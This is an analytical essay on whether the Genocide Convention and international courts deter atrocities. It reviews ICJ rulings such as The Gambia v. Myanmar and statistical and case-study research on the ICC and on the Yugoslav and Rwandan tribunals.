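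South Africa sued Israel in December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Four weeks later, in January 2024, the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to prevent and punish incitement, and to let in humanitarian aid. In March it added more detailed instructions on aid, and in May it ordered Israel to halt any offensive in the city of Rafah that could inflict conditions of life capable of destroying Palestinians in Gaza as a group. Israel denies genocide and maintains that it was fighting Hamas in self-defence. The Court has not yet ruled on whether Israel broke the Convention.

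Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 for exporting arms to Israel, relying in part on the duty to prevent genocide. The Court voted fifteen to one against ordering Germany to stop the exports. Germany had told the judges that the value of military exports it approved for Israel fell from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. The fall began well before Nicaragua sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain most of it, though the German government may have been worried about its legal position all along.

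Sudan made a similar claim against the United Arab Emirates in March 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide against the Masalit, a people of western Darfur, by arming and financing the Rapid Support Forces. The Emirates deny the accusation. Because of the Emirates' reservation to Article IX, the Court rejected Sudan's request for emergency measures in May and removed the case from its list by nine votes to seven. Less than six months later the Rapid Support Forces carried out the massacres at El Fasher. An order might well have changed nothing, but because of the reservation the judges never considered the evidence.

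### The Gambia v. Myanmar

In August 2017 an armed Rohingya group attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. The army responded with what it called clearance operations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, the Court found that the army's forces killed at least 10,000 people and destroyed all or part of about 392 villages, and that more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019, and the judges heard the evidence in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 they ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide.

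The outcome on each claim shows that the Court did not simply accept The Gambia's case:

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Myanmar committed genocide | Upheld, 9–6 |
| It failed to prevent genocide | Upheld, 9–6: it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined in the attacks |
| It failed to punish those responsible | Upheld, 11–4 |
| It failed to pass the laws that the Convention requires | Upheld, 14–1 |
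| It directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide | Rejected, 14–1 |

Of the five acts that can amount to genocide, the Court found three: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. The Gambia had also alleged that Myanmar imposed conditions of life calculated to destroy the Rohingya physically. Elmahmoud, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026), explains that the Court rejected this because nobody had shown that the conditions were capable of destroying a substantial part of the group. (EJIL: Talk! is the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.)

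In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges of the International Court of Justice split mainly over intent. The Court groups the evidence under four headings. The first is context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech and earlier military operations against the Rohingya. The second is selective targeting: soldiers attacked Rohingya villages, and the authorities later settled other communities on the land they had burned and razed. The third is sexual violence and the targeting of children, which attack the foundations of the group. The fourth is how systematic and large the operations were. The judges then considered whether anything other than an intent to destroy the group could explain this pattern.

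Myanmar said its operations were counter-terrorism. The Court accepted that Myanmar's posts had been attacked, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". Even the dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought the army may have wanted to expel the Rohingya, or to punish them collectively for the attacks, and that either motive could reasonably explain the evidence. If either is reasonable, intent to destroy is not the only reasonable inference, and the claim fails. Expulsion has some force as an explanation, because about seventy people fled for each one the Court found to have been killed.

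Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that all the judges accepted that an army can have several aims at once, so showing that it wanted to expel people doesn't by itself rule out genocide. The two sides disagreed about whether that aim explained the evidence so well that nothing pointed to a wish to destroy the people as well. Attacks on people in flight, which the judgment examines at length, matter here because an army that only wanted a population gone would have little reason to kill people who were already leaving. It might still do so out of vengeance or to frighten the rest into leaving faster, so the attacks support the majority's view but don't settle the question.

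The six dissenters were Judges Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress. A party with no national on the Court may appoint a judge for the case. Myanmar appointed Kress, who dissented, and The Gambia appointed Pillay, who joined the majority. The permanent judges divided eight to five. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that no appeal is possible.

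Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this blurring will not necessarily strengthen the Convention. The Court reaffirmed that driving people from their homes is not in itself genocide, but held that losing relatives, home and any prospect of return can cause psychological harm serious enough to count as a genocidal act. According to Elmahmoud, the dissenters questioned whether the evidence showed harm that severe, and warned against confusing the suffering of displaced people with the elements of genocide.

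But the judgment probably did not make genocidal intent much easier to prove. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Milanovic finds that the Court mostly restated earlier law on definitions and proof. It kept the "fully conclusive" standard, although one of its judges, Hilary Charlesworth, had invited it to reconsider. Milanovic regards that standard as practically indistinguishable from proof beyond reasonable doubt, the test for a criminal conviction. The difference from the Croatian case was the evidence. The Court gave considerable weight to the work of a UN body that had gathered evidence on Myanmar to the criminal standard. It relied more cautiously on a UN fact-finding mission that had needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" its conclusions, though it judged the mission's methods rigorous.

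Milanovic also explains why the result does not transfer easily to Gaza. Most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed them, so no rule on choosing targets in battle could have justified the killings. Most deaths in Gaza happened during hostilities, where a court has to consider whether an attack was aimed at fighters. The judgment does hold that a killing can count as a genocidal act even if it was lawful under the laws of war, and that breaches of those laws can be evidence of intent.

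The Court ordered Myanmar to end its continuing breaches, investigate and prosecute suspects, and change its laws. Myanmar must also let displaced Rohingya return safely, restore or replace their property, and pay compensation for the remaining harm. It has two years to report on the steps it has taken. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). A week after the judgment, President Min Aung Hlaing announced that Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate, without naming them, as Reuters reported in *Myanmar says it will not fully comply with ICJ genocide orders* (2026). He commanded the armed forces in 2017, so the investigation that the Court ordered his government to conduct could implicate him.

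If Myanmar refuses to comply with a judgment of the Court, The Gambia can turn to the UN Security Council under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. The International Commission of Jurists' *Myanmar* (2026) recommends considering this route, but any permanent member could veto enforcement. More than 1.2 million Rohingya remain in camps in Bangladesh, according to the Lowy Institute's *ICJ genocide ruling*.

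### Can the Convention prevent genocide?

The final rulings come far too late to protect the people they concern. The judgment on Srebrenica came almost twelve years after the massacre, the Croatian one more than twenty years after the killing began, and the one on Myanmar after nine. The rulings could still prevent later atrocities if future leaders feared such a finding or came to share the Court's condemnation. When Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing rejected the ruling, he complained that the word "genocide" had damaged his country's reputation, so the label evidently does a government some harm. The ruling is too recent for anyone to have measured whether that harm restrains others. Min Aung Hlaing's own career counts against a deterrent effect, since he seized power in 2021, while the case was pending, and later became president.

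The strict test of intent adds to the delay, because most of the evidence of intent comes from the killing itself. In the Myanmar case, the judges relied on the scale of the operations, the repetition of the same methods in village after village, and what the authorities built on the ruins. None of this would have been visible in the first week, and counter-insurgency would have looked like a reasonable explanation. A court that demands more certainty about a pattern of conduct has to wait for more of the pattern to be complete before it can rule. A lower standard would shorten the delay somewhat, but it would make wrongful findings more likely, and the Court would still rule late because it hears witnesses years after the killing.

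The usual reply is that the duty to prevent begins before anyone can prove that genocide is happening. The Court held in 2007 that it arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A government with influence over the likely killers must act then. On this view, the "fully conclusive" standard of proof applies only to assigning blame afterwards and does not excuse waiting.

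This is a correct reading of the law, but in the same judgment the Court held that a state can be found to have broken the duty only if genocide actually takes place. So although the duty begins earlier, a government that keeps arming likely killers can't be found in breach beforehand. It can't be found in breach at all if the killing stops short of genocide or if the judges are not convinced of genocidal intent.

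Emergency orders are therefore the only tool the Court can use in time. Myanmar's record under the order of January 2020 is mixed at best. All seventeen judges voted for the order, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*, and Myanmar had to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, restrain its forces, preserve evidence and report regularly to the Court. In April 2020 the government, then still partly civilian, issued directives telling officials and soldiers not to commit genocide, destroy evidence or spread hatred, but it left the discriminatory citizenship law in place. Its reports to the Court became public only recently, so for most of the case outsiders could not check what it claimed to have done.

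The Court's final judgment examines three of these measures separately, to decide whether Myanmar had met its legal obligations. It is harder to tell whether the order protected anyone. There was no second campaign on the scale of 2017, but by 2020 the army had driven most of the Rohingya out of northern Rakhine, so far fewer were left there to attack. Abuses continued, and in 2024 the army forced Rohingya men to fight for it against the Arakan Army, a rebel force drawn from the state's Buddhist majority. Witnesses accused the rebels of massacring Rohingya too. Roughly 150,000 more people fled to Bangladesh between early 2024 and mid-2025. The Court could not have ordered the Arakan Army to do anything, because only states can be parties to its cases. This is a serious limit, because armed groups now commit many of the world's mass killings.

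The Court's other orders look no more effective. Yugoslavia had been under an order for over two years when the men of Srebrenica were killed. Gaza's health ministry, which includes fighters in its count, put the death toll at about 26,000 at the time of the first order to Israel and more than 70,000 by late 2025. Israel agreed to open more aid routes in April 2024, a week after the Court's second order, but it announced this hours after the American president had told its prime minister that US policy would depend on such steps. The threat from Israel's main arms supplier is the likelier cause.

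The orders probably look less useful than they are, because states go to court over the worst conflicts, after diplomacy has failed. Four orders, to Yugoslavia, Russia, Myanmar and Israel, are also too few for a statistical test. Still, there is no good evidence that any of the four caused a large reduction in killing.

The Convention might also work without any court, if governments took their duty to prevent genocide seriously. The United States faced this test twice. In May 1994, in the fourth week of the Rwandan genocide, a US government discussion paper warned officials to be careful with the word "genocide", because using it could commit the country to "do something". The officials evidently thought the Convention had some force, and responded by avoiding the word. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the killing in Darfur genocide, but told the Senate in the same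 testimony that the finding required no new action.

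## Statistical studies of whether prosecutions deter

The ICJ can rule only against states, so it cannot imprison anyone. International criminal courts try individuals, and their supporters hope this will deter leaders and commanders in a way the ICJ cannot. Researchers have tested this by comparing killings across many countries and years. Most find less killing by governments that have joined the ICC or come under its investigation. It is much less clear that the court caused the difference, and the threat of prosecution seems to make some leaders and armed groups more dangerous.

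### What it takes to deter a leader

The standard reasoning comes from the economics of crime. A leader who is considering a massacre will hold back if

p × C + K > G

where p is the chance that he will be punished, C is how bad the punishment would be for him, K is everything else the massacre would cost him, such as foreign aid, and G is what he would gain.

For a leader fighting a rebellion, the gain from mass killing is often survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he counts losing power, which would mean death or exile, as a loss of 100. He thinks he has a 40% chance of losing power if he spares civilians and a 25% chance if he massacres the rebels' supporters, so the massacre reduces his expected loss by 15. He expects to lose 5 from sanctions. He counts a long sentence in The Hague as a loss of 60 but puts the chance of it at 2%, so the threat of prosecution adds only 1.2. These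 expected losses total 6.2, far below 15, so he orders the massacre.

Harsher sentences would not stop the leader. Even if prison were as bad as death, the threat would be worth only 2, and the penalty would have to be five times worse than death to change his mind. But if the chance of punishment rose from 2% to 17%, the existing penalty would be enough. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, doubling a sentence from 20 years to 40 makes it only about 15% worse to him, whereas doubling the chance of punishment doubles the threat. Research on ordinary crime is consistent with this. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, cite a large study of developing countries in which higher conviction rates were associated with less crime, even after controlling for the death penalty.

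The ICC has given leaders little reason to expect punishment. *Without an army*, an article on the effects of ICC indictments, reports that the court convicted only ten people in roughly its first twenty years. The court also depends on governments to make arrests.

But a court can also deter a leader by raising the other losses he expects. An investigation may turn donors, voters or his own troops against him even if nobody arrests him, which Jo and Simmons call social deterrence. If an investigation raised the expected loss of aid in the example from 5 to 14, the leader would hold back even with the chance of arrest still at 2%.

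### Governments that join the court

Jo and Simmons studied the governments of 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups. They used the Uppsala data to count the civilians each one deliberately killed in each year from 1989 to 2011. They controlled for whether a civil war was under way, how democratic the country was and how many civilians the rebels were killing.

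Governments that had ratified the Rome Statute killed about 47% fewer civilians than those that had not. Governments also killed fewer civilians where national law covered international crimes, and in periods when the ICC's prosecutor was opening more cases worldwide. Two other results fit the idea of social deterrence. Among governments that had ratified, those that received more aid killed fewer civilians, and each additional human rights organisation in a country was associated with three to six fewer deaths. Neither aid nor the number of organisations made much difference in countries that had not ratified.

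These percentages are large, but they apply to mostly small death tolls. With Rwanda in 1994 excluded, the average government in the sample killed 34 civilians a year, and most killed none. A 47% reduction from that average would save about 16 lives per country per year. The study therefore offers little evidence about governments that kill tens of thousands.

The original results for rebels were weaker, and a correction weakened them further. Jo and Simmons had reported that rebels did not respond to ratification but killed about 17% fewer civilians when the prosecutor was more active. They also saw signs that disciplined separatist groups, which need foreign recognition, showed more restraint after the court opened in 2002. The political scientist Michael Broache later found duplicate entries in the rebel data. In the corrected analysis by Jo and Simmons (2017), rebels killed about 70%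 more civilians in countries that had ratified. The reduction linked to the prosecutor's activity shrank to about 11% and was only marginally significant. Separatists did kill fewer civilians than other rebels, but the data do not show that the ICC contributed to this. The error did not affect the results for governments.

Selection effects could explain both the lower killing by governments and the higher killing by rebels. *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* (Vinjamuri and Snyder, 2015), an openGlobalRights essay about an early draft of the study, argues that the rulers most likely to commit atrocities stay out of the court. Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria, which committed some of the worst atrocities of the period, never joined. Other governments join because they face brutal rebels and hope the prosecutor will go after those rebels. In that case, countries that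 ratify would have milder governments and more violent rebels than other countries, even if the court had no effect.

Vinjamuri and Snyder add that in many of the countries that ratified, killing had already fallen in the year or so before they did. They also object that Jo and Simmons's draft measured the prosecutor's activity as a worldwide total. Every country therefore has the same value in a given year, and any other worldwide change at the same time could produce the same pattern. Killing continued in Sudan and Libya after the Security Council referred them to the court, but neither country had ratified the court's treaty, so these failures do not count against the finding on ratification.

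Jo and Simmons anticipated much of this. They compared countries that had joined the court with similar countries that had not, allowed for changes in civil liberties, and checked that wars were not simply becoming less deadly. The results for governments held up. But as Vinjamuri and Snyder point out, such comparisons can't account for whether a ruler privately expects the opposition to grow stronger, and that expectation may determine both whether he joins the court and whether he later kills.

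*In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (Appel 2018) found that governments that had ratified the Rome Statute abused human rights less, a conclusion similar to Jo and Simmons's. Appel used several statistical methods meant to deal with selection, which makes the finding less likely to depend on one particular choice of method. He argues that investigations harm governments throughout the process, well before any verdict. However, his results concern human rights abuses in general, and a government that tortures fewer prisoners has not necessarily become less likely to commit a massacre.

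### Investigations, trials and sentences

Dancy finds no clear effect of ratification when he compares countries mainly with their own past. He studies nearly every country from 1989 to 2020 (5,409 country-years) and tries to explain how many civilians died from one-sided violence in each country each year. He controls for lasting differences between countries and for war, democracy, income and population. He also asks whether courts affect only the country whose nationals they try, or also its region and the whole world.

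| What happened | Deaths in the same country | Deaths across the region | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ICC investigated | About 370 fewer a year | Slightly fewer (weak evidence) | No clear difference |
| A temporary tribunal had jurisdiction | About 165 more a year | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Courts had begun more trials | Fewer | No clear difference | More |
| Courts had imposed more or longer sentences | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |

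The result for temporary tribunals probably reflects where states create them. The Yugoslav tribunal opened in the middle of a war, and the massacres at Srebrenica and in Kosovo followed. The tribunal failed to prevent those massacres, but that does not mean it caused them.

The figure of 370 for ICC investigations should be treated with similar caution. It is about seven times the average of roughly 53 deaths per country-year. Most countries had far fewer than 370 deaths to begin with, so their deaths could not have fallen by that many. The estimate must come largely from a few very violent countries, where it is hard to separate the effect of an investigation from the tendency of extreme violence to subside anyway.

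Statisticians call this tendency regression to the mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 countries has a 20% chance every year of suffering 1,000 deaths and otherwise suffers 125, for an average of 300 a year. The ICC's prosecutor investigates the 20 or so countries with 1,000 deaths, and the investigations have no effect. The next year those countries average 300 deaths, a drop of 700. The other countries also average 300, a rise of 175. Someone who compared the two groups' changes would wrongly conclude that each investigation had prevented 875 deaths.

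Dancy's method is less vulnerable than this because he compares the years of an investigation with all of a country's other years, not just the worst one. Suppose the data also cover the three years before the bad one, when the investigated countries averaged the usual 300 deaths a year. Including the bad year, they average 475 deaths a year before the investigation and 300 afterwards. The imaginary effect shrinks to 175 deaths a year but does not disappear. Dancy allows for whether a war is under way, but not for how deadly it has recently been.

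Jo and Simmons argue the opposite. The prosecutor gives priority to grave cases, and grave violence tends to recur, so any improvement in those countries is more impressive. This is true of conflicts that stay violent for decades, such as the one in eastern Congo, but not of sudden peaks, such as violence around a disputed election. The ICC has investigated both kinds, so nobody can tell from the averages alone whether they overstate or understate the court's effect.

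Dancy leaves out one country-year, Rwanda in 1994. About 20 times as many civilians died there as in any other episode in the data, and the Security Council created the Rwandan tribunal just after the worst of the killing. If he had included it, this timing would have dominated his estimate of the courts' effect. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the same timing problem remains in the rest of the data in a milder form. The omission also means that his results cover fewer deaths than occurred in Rwanda alone. An average of 53 deaths over 5,409 country-years comes to roughly 290,000, compared with half a million or more in Rwanda.

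### Fear or condemnation

Dancy's main claim is that courts prevent atrocities more through expression (branding conduct as wrong) than through fear. He had already argued in *Searching for Deterrence at the International Criminal Court* (2017) that the ICC reduces violence by stigmatising it, not by punishing people. In his 2024 study he tries to measure the two effects separately. He uses investigations and the start of trials to measure deterrence, because a commander can see from them that his own risk has gone up. He uses sentences to measure expression.

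To measure sentences, Dancy scores each convicted person from 1, for less than a year in prison, to 6, for life, and adds up the scores of everyone international courts have convicted so far. Two sentences of four to nine years therefore count as much as one life sentence. More punishment is associated with fewer deaths in the same country, in its region and worldwide, whereas investigations and trials are associated with fewer deaths mainly in the country concerned. He concludes that fear has a local effect, while condemnation has an effect worldwide.

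He defends his use of prison sentences in two ways. Criminologists have found that severity adds little to deterrence, so if long sentences reduce killing, they probably do it in some other way. Sentences also come late. Bosnian Serb leaders began to worry about the Yugoslav tribunal around 1997, when arrests became common, but most convictions came in the mid-2000s, after everyone knew the tribunal could catch people.

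But prison sentences measure more than expression. Dancy's total rises with every conviction as well as with longer terms. Each conviction shows that a trial is likely to end in prison, and the certainty of punishment is what deters. King and Meernik, whose work on the former Yugoslavia Dancy cites, found that human rights violations fell in years when the tribunal passed more sentences, and took this as evidence that certainty of apprehension deters. Sentences also keep dangerous people locked up, which could reduce killing in their own country even if nobody else was deterred or persuaded.

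Another problem with the worldwide result is that every country gets the same total in a given year, so the 5,409 observations contain only 32 different values, one per year. Totals of trials and sentences also rise together, since trials lead to sentences a few years later. In both the regional and the worldwide analysis, Dancy's estimates for trials and sentences are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. This often happens when a model cannot separate two variables and instead reflects the gap between them. That gap was wide in the late 1990s, when the tribunals had many defendants and few convictions, and later narrowed. Anything else that changed over that time could produce the same result.

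Events since 2020 also count against the theory. The cumulative total of sentences was higher in 2025 than ever before, yet one-sided violence killed more people that year than in any year since 1994. Condemnation might still have some effect that the growing number of wars has outweighed. A better test would look for cases where only one explanation applies. For example, researchers could study whether soldiers whom no court can reach change their views after a widely reported judgment.

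### When prosecution makes leaders more dangerous

An ICC warrant can make a leader who has already ordered massacres more likely to order another. Suppose the leader in the earlier example has ordered massacres before, and losing power would mean comfortable exile, which he counts as a loss of only 30. Another massacre would make him 15 percentage points less likely to lose power, so it is worth 4.5 to him. Sanctions would be a loss of 5, so he holds back. Then the ICC issues a warrant and no country will take him in, so losing power means prison, a loss of 60. The same massacre is now worth 9, and it would add little to the punishment he expects because he is already wanted, so he goes ahead.

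Dancy cites 2018 research by Daniel Krcmaric on how international justice can prolong wars by closing off exile for leaders responsible for atrocities. A leader who has not committed atrocities still has the option of exile, and the prospect of losing it gives him a reason not to start. The political scientist Michael Gilligan made this argument in a theoretical model in 2006. The court may therefore deter potential perpetrators while making current ones harder to remove.

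Alyssa Prorok's 2017 study, summarised in Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, covered civil wars in 48 countries during the ICC's first eleven years. She found no sign that the court's involvement helped to end wars, and evidence that it lengthened them when leaders had little to fear at home. Leaders who expected their domestic enemies to execute or torture them took less notice of the court, because imprisonment in The Hague was less frightening. A few wanted men have surrendered to the court for safety.

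A longer war usually gives armed groups more time to kill civilians, but the ICC may still restrain them while the fighting goes on. Prorok thinks the ICC reduces atrocities overall but makes peace harder to reach. Nobody has shown whether this restraint saves more lives than are lost because the war continues.

*Without an army* examines what armed groups do after the ICC indicts someone connected to them. Attacks on civilians fall substantially at first, but return to their earlier level if the court keeps up the punishment. The article's explanation is "assurance", the groups' belief, often mistaken, that the court will ease off if they stop attacking. This fits the deterrence calculation, which depends on how much better off a commander would be if he stopped. The threat gives him no reason to stop if he faces the same punishment either way. The ICC could offer more plea bargains, but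 victims might see that as letting killers negotiate their way out of justice.

Research on sexual violence is also discouraging. Dancy reports that a 2023 study by Broache and Juhi Kore found that ICC interventions may increase sexual violence by government forces, though it offered no general explanation. Prorok describes the study more cautiously, saying it shows that the court does not seem to prevent sexual violence. Rape is harder to count than killing, and an investigation may encourage more victims to come forward, so some of the apparent increase could come from better reporting.

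Researchers disagree about whom the ICC deters. Jo and Simmons found stronger effects on governments than on rebels, while Jacqueline McAllister's 2023 study of African civil wars found stronger effects on rebels. Dancy notes that rebels have so far been easier to arrest. Governments can protect their own officials, and Alleyne and Morales-Arilla (2026), in *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action*, describe the ICC's influence on killings by the Venezuelan state as narrow. Jo and Simmons would reply that governments depend more than rebels on aid and reputation. Both mechanisms may be real, but the finding reverses when researchers change the sample, so it is a weak basis for predicting what a particular leader will do.

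### Foreign refuge and foreign backers

More than half of rebel groups have a presence in another country, and Kim (2026), in *The Double Bind of International Justice*, examines what happens when they risk prosecution both there and at home. If both the home country and the host country have ratified the Rome Statute, rebels kill about 146 fewer civilians a year. If the ICC is investigating at home while courts in the host country are trying foreigners for such crimes, the predicted reduction is about 164. When only one of these is happening, the estimates point towards more killing. Kim suggests that rebels who are losing a refuge abroad but could still get an amnesty at home attack civilians to strengthen their position in negotiations. On this account, rebels who risk prosecution in both places have no refuge, so they avoid attention and keep fighting.

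Partial enforcement could plausibly be worse than none, but Kim has few cases of full enforcement. His model implies that a war with both an investigation at home and trials abroad is more than 200,000 times less likely to end in a given year than a war with neither. That is too large to be a real effect of any law, and Kim attributes the size of the estimate to how rarely the two coincide. The estimates of lives saved under that combination may be unreliable for the same reason.

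*Justice v. The Terminator*, a recent conference paper by Jo, Simmons and Park, studies arrest warrants, which unlike investigations name a particular suspect. It covers 385 armed groups from 1989 to 2019, and compares groups whose leaders or members faced warrants with groups that had similar strength, circumstances and recent records of killing. This deals with regression to the mean better than Dancy's method does, because the comparison groups had been killing at a similar rate.

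The effect of a warrant depended on how much support a group had from foreign states, natural resources and local people. Groups with weak support killed about five fewer civilians a month over the 13 months from the date of the warrant, or 65 fewer in all. Groups with strong support killed about two more a month, or 26 more in all. Jo and colleagues also found that foreign support fell for about four years after a warrant. They conclude that warrants work mainly by making it awkward for other governments to keep backing a wanted man. If so, a warrant deters killing more by threatening a group's foreign support than by raising the chance of punishment.

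This is the most specific account so far of how the court might reduce killing, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimated effect on killing is based on only five groups with warrants, and the estimated effect on foreign support on only two, the Lord's Resistance Army from Uganda and a Rwandan Hutu group in eastern Congo. The reduction in killing is also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard that allows a one in ten chance of finding an effect when there is none.

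Cacciatori and Kivimäki also doubt that fear explains the court's influence in *The International Criminal Court and Organised Violence* (2025). They examined all 15 ICC operations and found that deaths from organised violence fell after investigations, but fell less where great powers had committed military resources. They infer that the court does better through cooperation and dialogue than through threats. However, great powers tend to send forces to the wars that are hardest to stop, which may be a simpler explanation for the smaller declines. The figures also include soldiers killed in battle, so a fall could mean that the fighting died down without either side treating civilians any better.

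## Case studies of tribunals during and after particular wars

A statistical study can show that killing fell after a court acted, but not whether any commander knew or cared what the court did. Researchers who study a single war closely can ask fighters whether they had heard of the court, look for orders that changed after an indictment, and check whether something else that month might explain the fall in killing. But former fighters have good reason to tell an interviewer that they respected the law, and findings from one war are weak evidence about others.

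### What the courts have produced

How much a commander has to fear depends partly on what courts have done to others.

| Court | People accused | Convicted of atrocity crimes | Acquitted | Time from crime to first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslav tribunal | 161 | About 90 | 18 | 16 months for a soldier who confessed; 22 years for the general Ratko Mladić |
| Rwandan tribunal | 93 | About 60 | 14 | 4 years for the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu; 14 for the army officer Théoneste Bagosora |
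| ICC | More than 60 warrants and 9 summonses | 10 | 4 | 4 years for the destruction of shrines in Timbuktu; about 22 for the first Darfur verdict |

The numbers of ICC warrants, summonses and acquittals come from the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*, which also counts 32 suspects at large in early 2026. Published totals of ICC convictions vary, partly because some include convictions for witness tampering. JusticeInfo, a news site that covers war crimes trials, complains in *Welcome to the ICC "Facts and figures"* that the court's own statistics confuse the public. The table counts ten people convicted of atrocity crimes, excluding anyone whose conviction was overturned on appeal.

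All ten belonged to armed groups or militias when they committed their crimes. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts six suspects in eastern Congo, all leaders of armed groups. Judges convicted three and acquitted one, and the other two never stood trial. In the most recent verdict, on 23 September 2026, judges convicted Mahamat Said, a rebel commander from the Central African Republic. According to *ICC convicts C.Africa rebel leader* (2026), he oversaw beatings in a prison unit in 2013.

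Ali Kushayb, who led a militia allied with Sudan's government, committed his crimes in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. The ICC issued a warrant for him in 2007, he surrendered in 2020, and judges convicted him in October 2025. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that his victims were still waiting for reparations in September 2026. Within three weeks of his conviction, the Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of the same militias, began the massacres at El Fasher. The verdict evidently did not stop them, but it was unlikely to, since they had already besieged the city for more than a year.

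Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, is the most powerful person now on trial. The International Criminal Court issued a secret warrant for him on 7 March 2025, and the Philippines surrendered him five days later. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the charges list 84 murders as a sample of a much higher toll, and that prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses. He had left office almost three years before his arrest, and his family had fallen out with his successor. The rulers convicted by older tribunals, including Rwanda's wartime prime minister and the Bosnian Serb president, had also lost power before they were convicted.

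### The Yugoslav tribunal

Because the Yugoslav tribunal opened mid-war, researchers can compare how the same armed groups behaved before and after. *Casting a Shadow Over Ongoing Conflicts* (McAllister 2013) describes how little these groups had to fear at first. The tribunal had no offices until 1994 and no chief prosecutor until late that year. Its first indictment named a low-ranking Bosnian Serb camp commander. In early 1995, as Bosnian Serb forces prepared to attack Srebrenica, it had cases against only a handful of minor figures. *Justice, Peace and Deterrence in the former Yugoslavia* (Vinjamuri 2013) explains that British and American leaders had backed the tribunal reluctantly because they worried that prosecutions would hinder a peace settlement.

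Within weeks of the Srebrenica massacre, the prosecutor, Richard Goldstone, indicted Mladić and the Bosnian Serb president, Radovan Karadžić. Neither surrendered, but the indictments changed who could negotiate. Goldstone threatened to resign if Karadžić attended the peace talks in Dayton, Ohio, and the United States warned that it would arrest him there. The Bosnian Serbs were losing ground and needed a deal, so they let Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, negotiate for them. McAllister adds that Bosnia's president would have boycotted the talks if Karadžić had been there. On this account, the tribunal helped to end the killing less by deterring Karadžić, who had an interest in continuing it, than by keeping him out of the talks. This depended on the American government wanting the talks to succeed.

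McAllister published the finished study in 2020. It covers fourteen armed groups and draws on hundreds of interviews with veterans and witnesses. According to the summary in *When Tribunals Deter Atrocities*, she found notable deterrence only where three conditions held together:

- Prosecutors had enough support. They relied on outside governments for evidence, access to crime scenes and arrests.
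- The group depended on liberal constituencies, meaning supporters who might turn away from it over war crimes.
- The group had a centralised command, so that leaders who wanted restraint could impose it.

Enforcement became much stronger in 1997, when NATO troops in Bosnia began arresting suspects they had previously left alone. The Wilson Center's *Bending the Arc* credits the later arrests of the most notorious leaders to Western pressure combined with political change inside Serbia. Yet in 1998 and 1999 Serbian forces killed thousands of Kosovo Albanians and drove out more than 800,000. McAllister's conditions would predict this. Milošević had a centralised police and army, and he could see that the tribunal was making arrests, but he did not owe his power to people who would abandon him over atrocities.

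The conditions are plausible, but they need testing on other wars. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, so fourteen groups provide fewer than two examples of each on average. McAllister also changed her explanation while studying these wars. Her 2013 draft had two conditions, outside support for the tribunal and how much leaders stood to gain from atrocities, and did not treat centralised command separately. An explanation adjusted to fit a set of cases will fit them better than it fits new ones. Groups that rely on liberal supporters also have a reason to spare civilians even without a court, although McAllister's comparison with the years before the tribunal helps to separate the tribunal's effect from the supporters'.

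### Libya and Darfur

The Security Council referred Libya to the ICC in February 2011, less than two weeks after Muammar Gaddafi's forces began shooting protesters. Hillebrecht (2016), in *The Deterrent Effects of the International Criminal Court*, examined violence against civilians during the crisis that followed. She used daily records of events, which can show a week-long effect that annual totals would miss. She found that violence fell immediately after the court issued statements and warrants. In her words, quoted by Dancy, "actors on the ground took note and improved their human rights practices".

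However, NATO began bombing Gaddafi's forces three weeks after the referral, so it is hard to tell whether commanders feared a trial or an air strike. A brief drop in violence may also mean that it was only postponed. Dancy notes that James Meernik, using the same database, found that deadly repression of human rights protests increased over time in several countries under ICC investigation. The two findings are compatible if governments become more careful for some days after an announcement and then resume their earlier behavior.

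In Darfur, whether ICC action reduced or increased killing seems to have depended on the stage of the case. Hörtnagl's master's dissertation, summarised in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocities?* (2021), estimates how reported civilian deaths changed in the 90 days after each of six ICC actions between 2005 and 2012, allowing for news coverage and the intensity of the fighting. Deaths fell to about a third after the Security Council referred Darfur to the court in 2005. They rose more than fivefold after the first warrants, for Ali Kushayb and a government minister, Ahmed Harun, and fell again after some of the later actions.

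These multiples are too large to take at face value. Killing in Darfur had peaked in 2003 and 2004, so some of the fall in 2005 would probably have happened anyway. Also, 90 days is short enough for one offensive to dominate the count. But the warrants clearly did not restrain Sudan's government. It kept Harun in office as minister for humanitarian affairs. When the court issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in March 2009, his government expelled thirteen foreign aid organisations, which left many people in Darfur without food or medical care.
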